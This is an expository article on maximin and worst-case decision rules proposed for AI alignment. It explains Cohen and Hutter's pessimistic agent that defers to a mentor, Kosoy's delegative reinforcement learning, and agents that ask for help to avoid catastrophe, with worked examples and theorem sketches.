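# Maximin and worst-case agents as alignment proposals

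## What does it mean to act on the worst case?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The chooser works out how badly each option could turn out and takes the one whose worst result is best. Statisticians studied the rule in the 1940s, and economists gave it an axiomatic basis in the 1980s. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, now propose to build maximin into artificial agents. They hope that an agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible result will avoid plans that look excellent on its best guess but are in fact disastrous.

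The usual alternative is to judge a plan by its average result. The two rules often agree, but they differ when a plan looks good under most hypotheses about the world and terrible under a few.

### Agents, hypotheses and expected value

At each step, an agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards. A hypothesis, or world-model, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything so far. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is one of the main proposals for a worst-case agent. It lets a hypothesis depend on the whole past, so that the agent can model worlds that never repeat a state.

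Given a policy π and a hypothesis h, the value of the policy is its expected reward over the future:

V(π, h) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range.

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true. It starts with a prior, a set of weights w(h) that sum to 1. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1. The result is the posterior. If one hypothesis gave an observation probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the ratio of their weights shifts threefold towards the better predictor. An expected-utility agent (utility is the economists' word for the score) then chooses the policy with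 the highest weighted average:

choose π to maximise Σ w(h) · V(π, h)

Maximizing expected value already accounts for the risk of ruin, because a hypothesis on which a plan ends in ruin lowers the plan's average in proportion to the hypothesis's weight. If the weights are sound, no other rule does better on average. The case for using a different rule is based on doubts about the inputs. The estimates may contain errors that choosing the plan with the highest average makes worse, or the agent may have no good grounds for any particular weights.

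### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Suppose that three options are all worth exactly zero, and that an analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the top option and believes its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. This happens because the top estimate is the most likely to have an upward error, so choosing by estimates favours options that the analyst has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

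The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when neighbouring true values lie one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original paper. In that case the analyst finds the best option 73 percent of the time but still overrates it. The expected disappointment also grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* cites a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty equal options. The same bias appears in online experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the product changes companies select for launch after a trial often have inflated effect estimates.

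Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst adjusts each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, and adjusts noisier estimates more. If the prior and the model of the errors are correct, this removes the bias entirely, so the optimizer's curse is not an argument against an ideal Bayesian. It is a problem for an agent whose prior or error model is wrong, and such an agent may search through millions of plans.

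A cruder remedy is to judge each option by a lower bound. Suppose a familiar option is worth 5 for certain, and ten new options are each worth 4, which the agent can estimate only with an error of standard deviation 3. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 8.6, and at least one exceeds 5 about 99 percent of the time. An agent that picks the highest estimate therefore gives up 5 for 4 nearly every time. If it first subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, a new option wins only if its original estimate exceeds 11, which happens in about 9 percent of cases. This margin works because the options differ in uncertainty; subtracting the same amount from every option would not change the ranking. The margin can also make the agent reject better options. If the new options are all really worth 6, the agent still chooses the familiar one about 61 percent of the time.

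A maximin agent keeps a plausible set H of hypotheses and evaluates each policy by its pessimistic value, the lowest expected reward that any hypothesis in H gives it. Hypotheses that fit the past tend to agree about actions the agent has often seen and disagree about untried ones, so untried actions tend to have lower worst-case values.

### Wald's rule and Ellsberg's urn

The statistician Abraham Wald arrived at the rule from a different direction. In his setting an unknown quantity θ describes the true state of affairs, and a decision procedure d has a risk r(θ, d), the loss to expect from it if θ is the truth. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, uses the name Bayes solution for the procedure that minimises the average risk under a prior. His minimax rule needs no prior:

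choose d to minimise the maximum over θ of r(θ, d)

Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so minimising the greatest loss is the same as maximising the least utility. In terms of agents and hypotheses:

maximin: choose π to maximise the minimum over h in H of V(π, h)

Wald thought this reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight had made a related distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. It was disputed for decades whether such uncertainty affects behaviour, because a person who professes ignorance may still bet as if they had a probability in mind.

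*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes bets on two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds 50 of each. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit those answers, because preferring that urn for red implies that red is more likely there, and preferring it for black implies that red is less likely there.

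His other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet on | Lowest chance of winning | Chance if black and yellow are equal |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". These preferences violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets should not depend on cases where both pay the same. Adding yellow to both bets should therefore not change which one people prefer. When Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, many of his subjects, including Savage, kept their answers.

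Ranking the bets by their worst expected payoff explains the pattern. Ranking them by their worst outcome does not, since every bet can pay nothing. The urn may contain no black balls, so the lowest chance of winning the bet on black is zero, while the chance of winning the bet on red is always one in three. In each pair of bets, people prefer the one with the higher lowest chance in the table. The worst-case agents proposed for alignment mostly use this milder form of pessimism. They assume the least favourable probabilities and judge each action by its expected result under them, rather than by its worst possible outcome.

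### From the urn to a decision rule

The possible contents of the single urn form a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one imprecise belief. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses credal sets to model knowledge too limited to support exact probabilities. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary, so a bet's expected payoff has a minimum. For this urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, black x and yellow 2/3 − x, with x from 0 to 2/3. The expected payoff of a bet is linear in x, so its lowest value is at one end of the range.

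Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, turned this into a general theory. Their rule scores an act f by

J(f) = the minimum over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is a credal set over the states of the world, u is a utility function and E_P is the average under the distribution P. They proved that a person's preferences fit this formula for some u and C exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the preferences rank all acts consistently, have no sudden jumps, and favour an act that is at least as good in every state. The other two carry the theory. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same sure payoff never reverses their order, which is a weaker demand than the usual axiom, where the common ingredient may be any act at all. Uncertainty aversion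 requires that someone who is indifferent between two acts never dislikes a mixture of them. In the urn of unknown ratio, a bet on red and a bet on black each have a worst chance of zero, but a fair coin toss between them wins half the time whatever the urn holds.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that a person's preferences determine C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between everything. But the size of C reflects the person's caution as well as their beliefs. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, considers a person who lets the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn range from 0 to 1. According to the formula, that person would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred. Most people are less cautious, and a range from 0.4 to 0.6 would describe them better, but that narrower range might reflect extra information or just a greater tolerance for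 uncertainty. If two people have the same utility function, the one more averse to uncertainty has the larger set. The designer of a worst-case agent therefore has to choose the agent's beliefs and its caution together.

### The rules compared

Savage proposed a different rule for uncertain choices, minimax regret. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best policy available under that hypothesis:

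minimax regret: choose π to minimise the maximum over h in H of [best V(π′, h) − V(π, h)]

Take an agent with three hypotheses, whose posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a choice between a familiar and a novel action.

| | h₁ (0.6) | h₂ (0.3) | h₃ (0.1) | Expected value | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Novel action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

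An expected-utility agent takes the novel action, which has an expected utility of 0.80, against 0.50 for the familiar one. An agent that minimises its largest regret also takes the novel action, because its largest regret is 0.3, under h₃, while the familiar action has a regret of 0.4 under h₁. A maximin agent takes the familiar action, because its worst-case utility is 0.5, against 0.2 for the novel one. It does this even though it assigns 90 percent probability to hypotheses under which the novel action is much better. It would make the same choice if h₃ had a weight of 0.01, as long as h₃ stayed in the plausible set.

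Minimax regret can change its ranking of two actions when a third is added, even if the third is not chosen. If the new action is worth 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 under the three hypotheses, the novel action falls short of the best available action by 0.8 under h₃, while the familiar action never falls short by more than 0.5. The regret minimiser therefore switches from the novel action to the familiar one. Maximin and expected value avoid this because they score each action independently of the others. Maximin and minimax regret can also select the same act, as they do in an example from Nakharutai and colleagues with five acts and a credal set over three states.

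Ellsberg did not recommend pure maximin either, because it ignores any evidence about likelihoods. He proposed scoring each act by ρ times its expected value plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected value, where ρ is the chooser's confidence in the best estimate. In the table above, the novel action then scores 0.2 + 0.6ρ and wins once ρ exceeds one half. He also saw that such a rule favours the status quo, perhaps even a risky one, because people think they know the odds of what they already do. An agent meant to avoid unprecedented disasters is supposed to favour the status quo, but this also leads to the standing objection that the agent will be useless.

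### Where the proposals differ

The hypotheses in the table could concern how the world works, as they do for Cohen and Hutter, or what people value. If they concern values, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are three candidate utility functions that assign different values to the same predicted outcome of the novel action. The arithmetic stays the same, but evidence affects the hypotheses differently. A wrong world-model loses weight when its predictions fail, but a hypothesis that is wrong only about human values can predict every physical event correctly and so lose no weight.

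Designers must also decide which hypotheses count as plausible. Cohen and Hutter rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and add them to the set, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a pessimism level β. In the example, the set is h₁ alone when β is 0.5, and h₁ and h₂ when β is 0.8. The agent takes the novel action in both cases. Once β reaches 0.9, the set must include h₃, and the agent declines the action. Cohen and Hutter also describe earlier robust planners that consider every transition probability within some error tolerance of an estimate, which presupposes that the agent has already explored everywhere, including failures. They report that Heger designed a learner in 1994 to maximise the worst possible return, and that Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

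The remaining choice is between one plausible set and a prior over many. An agent of the latter sort gives weights to sets H₁, H₂ and so on, finds the worst case inside each, and averages the results:

choose π to maximise Σ w(Hᵢ) · [minimum over h in Hᵢ of V(π, h)]

This rule reduces to expected utility when every set has a single member, and to maximin when there is only one set. If h₁ and h₂ form one set with weight 0.9 and h₃ forms its own set with weight 0.1, the novel action scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the agent takes it. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose beliefs are infradistributions (a generalisation of credal sets), can mix caution and averaging in this way.

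### Realizability and traps

If the true environment is in the plausible set, the maximin policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, because the pessimistic value is the minimum across that set. If the true environment is outside the set, this guarantee no longer holds, and a familiar action worth 0.5 under all three hypotheses may actually be worth 0.1. Most results in this area therefore assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Realizability alone does not ensure the guarantee, because a true hypothesis with little posterior weight can drop out of the plausible set, as h₃ does when β is 0.8.

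Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and argue that this assumption is not very restrictive if the class of hypotheses is large enough. Their leading example is the class of all semicomputable world-models, which includes, roughly, every world whose probabilities a computer program could approximate from below. But nobody could run an agent that uses this class, because its calculations are intractable in general. A practical agent would use a far smaller class, which would make realizability much harder to believe.

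Learning does not protect an agent that can fall into a trap while it learns. A trap is a state or action whose harm nothing can later undo. For example, an agent might have to make a single, permanent choice between two buttons. In one possible world, the left button brings a reward of 1 at every later step and the right button brings 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are reversed. If the agent presses left with probability q, its expected reward per step falls short of the best policy's by 1 − q in the first world and by q in the second. The larger shortfall is at least one half for any q, and the agent finds out which world it is in only after it can no longer change its choice. Cohen and Hutter cite traps as the reason regret bounds are impossible in general environments. A regret bound limits how far a learner falls short of the best policy for the true world.

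Maximin cannot choose between the two buttons, since each has a worst value of 0. It helps when there is a third option, such as pressing neither button and getting 0.3 in every world. A maximin agent presses neither, while an expected-utility agent that thinks the worlds equally likely presses a button for an average of 0.5. But the maximin agent has to know that the third option is safe, and it cannot learn this by trying everything. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent defers.

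## How does a pessimistic agent decide when to defer?

At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value, then either takes that policy's next action or lets the mentor choose. It needs the mentor as a source of new experience because a worst-case agent avoids actions it has rarely seen. If nobody ever tried those actions, its hypotheses could make different predictions about them forever, and the agent would never learn that a better course was safe.

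### Choosing a policy

The agent adds hypotheses to its plausible set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β. In the earlier table, an agent with β at 0.85 keeps h₁ and h₂ and takes the novel action, which has a pessimistic value of 0.8. An agent with β at 0.95 also keeps h₃ and takes the familiar action, which has a pessimistic value of 0.5.

The agent repeats the calculation at every step, so the plausible set changes as evidence comes in. Suppose h₃ gives each of the next two observations half the probability that h₁ and h₂ give it. The weight of h₃ then falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, and even the agent with β at 0.95 drops it and takes the novel action. But if h₃ differs from the others only in its predictions about the novel action, its weight will stay at 0.1 until someone takes that action.

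Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many world-models, but the agent does not have to check them all. Each observation multiplies a world-model's weight by a probability, so before rescaling the weight never exceeds its prior value. The agent can therefore check world-models from highest prior weight to lowest and stop once the rest have too little weight to enter the set.

Planning takes much more computation. The agent looks ahead until later rewards could change the value by no more than a chosen error, and it considers every history up to that point. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, it must look 44 steps ahead. Even with two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁴ histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. The planning algorithm also takes a new minimum at each step, so different hypotheses can supply the worst case at different points. The definition uses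 a single hypothesis for the whole future, so the algorithm can return a lower value than the definition gives.

### Choosing whether to defer

The agent also keeps a set of mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates their weights only on steps where the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set includes the mentor's true policy, but they do not assume that the policy is a good one. The agent decides whether to defer as follows:

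1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

Suppose β is 0.95, which makes Y 0.5, and the sampled mentor value X is 0.7. The agent defers if Z is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.1.

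The overall chance of deferring is an average over the hypotheses the agent might draw. If the agent is certain that the mentor would take the novel action, X is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the hypothesis. The corresponding chances of deferring are 0.2, 0.15 and 0, which average to 0.165 when weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β at 0.85, Y is 0.8, and the overall chance is only 0.03. The more pessimistic agent refuses to take the novel action itself, but it is more likely to let the mentor take it. If the action goes well, h₃ loses weight, and the agent may later take the action without help. Cohen notes in an informal summary of the work that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act.

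The noise Z must sometimes be arbitrarily small, so that any lasting advantage of the mentor, however slight, has some chance of causing a query. Z must also sometimes exceed 1. Since X and Y both lie between 0 and 1, this means that unless Y is zero, there is always some chance that the agent will act for itself and learn about its own policy.

Under this rule, the agent defers when the mentor might earn more reward. It does not look for signs of danger, except that it always defers when Y is zero, since every policy then earns no reward under some plausible hypothesis. This would happen in the earlier example of two permanent buttons, because each button earns nothing in one of the two possible worlds. The agent would treat the mentor's choice of button only as evidence about the mentor's policy, and would have to learn which world it was in from the reward that followed.

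### Why the agent catches up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's candidates. Write μ for the true environment, π_β for the pessimistic policy and π_m for the mentor's policy. For any margin ε > 0, however small, there comes a time after which

V(π_β, μ) ≥ V(π_m, μ) − ε

at every step. The probability that the agent queries the mentor also goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1.

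The proof starts from the fact that the plausible hypotheses come to agree with the truth. Cohen and Hutter measure the distance between two hypotheses by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any future event. Over time, either a hypothesis converges to the truth by this measure or its weight goes to zero. The true hypothesis's weight does not go to zero, and the limits of all the weights sum to 1. For any β below 1, the plausible set therefore ends up containing only hypotheses from a finite group whose weights do not go to zero, and all of these converge to the truth. The pessimistic value of the agent's actual behaviour then approaches its true value. This convergence applies only to behaviour that occurs, so the hypotheses can still disagree about an action that nobody takes.

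The next part of the proof assumes, for contradiction, that the value of the mentor's policy exceeds that of the agent's by at least 0.1 infinitely often. On each of those occasions the agent has at least a fixed chance of deferring, because the true hypotheses keep some weight and the noise can be small. It therefore sees the mentor's next step often enough for every plausible hypothesis to predict that step well. If the difference in value came from the reward at that step, the agent could raise its pessimistic value by copying the mentor for one step. But its policy already has the highest pessimistic value, so the difference must come from later rewards.

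The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the lead would have to come from rewards further and further in the future. Rewards more than k steps away can add at most γᵏ to the value. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is less than 0.1 after 22 steps, so the lead cannot exist.

The argument applies to every pair of world-model and mentor-model that keeps some weight, as well as to the true pair. Sampled mentor values therefore become less and less likely to exceed the pessimistic value by any noticeable margin, so the agent queries the mentor more and more rarely.

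The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

### Why rewards need a positive floor

Because the agent defers whenever Y is zero, its queries might never fade. If every reward in the true environment were zero, the true hypothesis would give every policy a value of zero, and the agent would defer at every step as long as that hypothesis stayed in the plausible set.

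Cohen and Hutter rule this out by assuming that every reward the agent actually receives is at least some positive number r_min. The value of any policy in the true environment is then at least

(1 − γ) · (r_min + γ·r_min + γ²·r_min + …) = r_min

The pessimistic value of the agent's behaviour approaches the true value, so the pessimistic value eventually stays above zero and the zero rule stops applying. The agent must still consider a reward of 0 possible, because the safety theorem relies on hypotheses in which reward stops. Cohen adds in his informal summary that if the designers failed to keep rewards above the floor, the safety results would still hold but the performance results would not.

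### What the asymptotic results leave open

Neither performance result establishes how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. The number of queries may also be unlimited, even though their probability goes to zero. If the agent queried with probability 1/t at step t, it would average about 7 queries in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million, and the total would grow without limit.

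The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state. If the agent fell into a trap early on, the result would still hold, because a mentor in the same trap could do no better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as defining regret relative to prior errors. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem therefore does not protect against traps, and that protection has to come from their separate safety theorem.

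Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they know of none for performance in environments as general as theirs. Other researchers have proved finite-time bounds by assuming more about the environment and the mentor.

### Kosoy's delegating agent

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a regret bound that counts the damage from traps. The bound requires the environment to be a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with finitely many states and actions. The agent has a finite number N of hypotheses and can delegate any action to an advisor, who plays the role of the mentor.

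Kosoy requires the advisor to be ε-sane, a condition Cohen and Hutter do not impose on their mentor. In every state, an ε-sane advisor never takes an action that reduces the best reward attainable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Each hypothesis describes both the environment and an advisor, who must be ε-sane in that environment, so the advisor's choices are evidence about the environment. In the two-button example, the advisor would never press the right button under one hypothesis and would never press the left under the other. If the advisor presses left, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis before it sees any reward.

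Kosoy's agent works as follows:

1. It divides time into intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis.
3. It checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
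4. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check and delegates when none does. Its caution differs from that of Cohen and Hutter's agent in that an action must be safe under every surviving hypothesis, but a single sampled hypothesis determines which action the agent proposes.

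If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the agent's value falls short of the best possible value by less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of actions, t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which the agent plans. If this horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the shortfall becomes 10 times smaller, and the bound on delegations becomes 10 times larger.

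The shortfall here is measured against the best policy for the true environment, so Kosoy's agent can do much better than an advisor who acts optimally only occasionally. But the bound grows with the number of hypotheses N (100 times as many hypotheses make it about 1,000 times larger), and it does not apply to an infinite class like Cohen and Hutter's. The designer must also fix the interval length and the discard threshold in advance to suit the chosen discount factor.

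### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) asks for help when its situation differs too much from those in which the mentor has already advised it. It doesn't use hypotheses about the environment, because Bayesian updating is often intractable. At each step the agent faces a situation x, described by n numbers, and its action a has some probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe. Its chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

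To learn from past answers, the agent needs them to carry over to similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. Copying the mentor's answer from a nearby situation is then almost as safe as asking again. They call this local generalization.

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof uses situations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many sections. Each section has its own correct action, which the agent cannot infer from the correct actions in other sections.

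For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent has asked about only 1,000 sections. It must guess in the other 9,000 and will guess wrong in about half of them, making about 450,000 mistakes. The risk of catastrophe averages only 0.000025 per mistake, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One condition they use is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of rules that switch to the second action above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can produce the second action at a low point and the first at a higher one. With this condition, the situations must also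 come from distributions that are not too concentrated. A stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, allows an adversary to choose each situation.

The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard learning method, to keep weights on the candidate policies, check them against the mentor at random times, and propose an action. The agent then finds the nearest past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help again.

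Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk. With n = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. In general, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The 2024 paper covers only how to avoid catastrophe, and an agent could do that without achieving anything else. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then follow separate paths, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps earning less reward than a mentor who avoided it.

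The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also limits both losses. Over T steps, total regret and the number of queries each grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step go to zero.

Both sets of bounds weaken quickly as n increases. The table applies the growth rates to a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so its entries show how the bounds scale, not what an agent would do.

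| n | Queries (2024) | Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | Queries (2025) | Average reward lost per step (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 agent would have to run about four million times longer to halve its average loss. It needs so many queries because it learns only by asking the mentor, whose answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

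They also acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that. Its guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can approach the best possible reward because it starts with hypotheses about the environment and has an advisor who sometimes acts optimally.

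A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) models learning without a mentor when mistakes can cause irreparable harm. It gives two impossibility results on when caution is necessary and how much it can help. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution.

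## What does the guarantee against unprecedented events cover?

Cohen and Hutter call their safety result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. Roughly, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause an event that has never happened before, although the mentor still might. The designers do not need to describe the event in advance or even think of it.

### The theorem

An event E, in this setting, is a set of histories that each end with an action, and E happens when an action completes one of them. Opening a certain valve while a tank is full is an event in this sense, and so is sending a thousandth message in one day. For any event that a program can recognise quickly enough,

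P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

The agent is the first to cause E if E has not happened before and the agent, rather than the mentor, chooses the action that completes it. As before, β is the pessimism level, μ is the true environment and w(μ) is its prior weight. The positive constant c_E depends on E. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

How quickly a program must recognise E depends on which world-models the agent considers. For this theorem, Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent considers every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory, and that one of them is the true environment. The program that recognises E must meet a slightly tighter limit because it runs again at every step. If a world-model may use about t³ operations in its first t steps, the program may use about t² operations to check for E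 at step t.

### A copy of the truth with a bad ending

The proof uses a hypothesis μ_E that matches μ's predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for E, so it stays within the limits and the agent's hypotheses include it. The constant c_E is the ratio of prior weights w(μ_E)/w(μ).

Until E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c_E and the agent cannot tell the two apart, however much it learns.

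Suppose μ_E is in the plausible set and the agent considers a policy whose next action would cause E. That policy earns nothing under μ_E, so its pessimistic value is zero. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor, as it always does when its best pessimistic value is zero. In both cases, the agent does not cause E itself.

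The plausible set holds more than a fraction β of the total weight, so the hypotheses outside it have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If μ_E alone weighs more than 1 − β, it must be in the set. Since μ_E has c_E times the weight of the truth, the agent can be the first to cause E only if the truth's weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower at some step.

### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

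The true model's weight can fall temporarily when something improbable happens. Such dips do not affect the performance results, which concern the long run. But a single dip could undermine safety, because the agent might drop μ_E from its plausible set for one step and cause E in that step.

Cohen and Hutter bound the probability that the true hypothesis's weight falls very low by tracking the inverse of that weight. For example, there might be two hypotheses with equal weights. The true one gives observation A probability 0.9 and observation B probability 0.1, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The true hypothesis starts with weight 1/2, so the inverse starts at 2.

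| Observation | True probability | New weight of the truth | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 |

The average of the new inverse is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. The inverse weight is one in general, because an observation x multiplies it by m(x)/μ(x), where m(x) is the average probability that the agent's hypotheses gave x, weighted by their posterior weights. The expected size of this factor is

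Σ μ(x) · m(x)/μ(x) = Σ m(x) = 1

By Doob's martingale inequality, a martingale that is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a share whose price is a martingale. If the price reached c times its starting value with probability greater than 1/c, a trader could buy the share, sell it at that price, and make a profit on average. No trading strategy can make a profit on average when the price is a martingale.

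The truth's weight therefore has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c, whatever policy the agent follows. Setting w(μ)/c equal to (1 − β)/c_E gives the bound in the theorem.

### How pessimistic the agent must be

Since c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E). Suppose that c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and that the truth has a prior weight of 0.5. For a failure probability of at most 1 percent, the designers need

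1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

This makes β about 0.999999995. The agent then drops μ_E only if the truth's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.005. With β at 0.95, the bound on the failure probability would be about 105,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The agent might still avoid E, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

The required pessimism rises steeply as the event or the environment becomes less likely under the prior:

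| c_E | w(μ) | Largest 1 − β for a 1 percent failure limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.5 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, an event that takes 20 more bits to describe has a c_E about a million times smaller. The true environment may also take many bits to describe, which would make w(μ) tiny. Cohen and Hutter think this matters less than it seems to, because the mentor could choose every action for the first N steps, and using the resulting posterior as a new prior could make w(μ) quite large. This would not improve c_E, though, because the ratio between the weights of μ_E and μ does not change until E happens.

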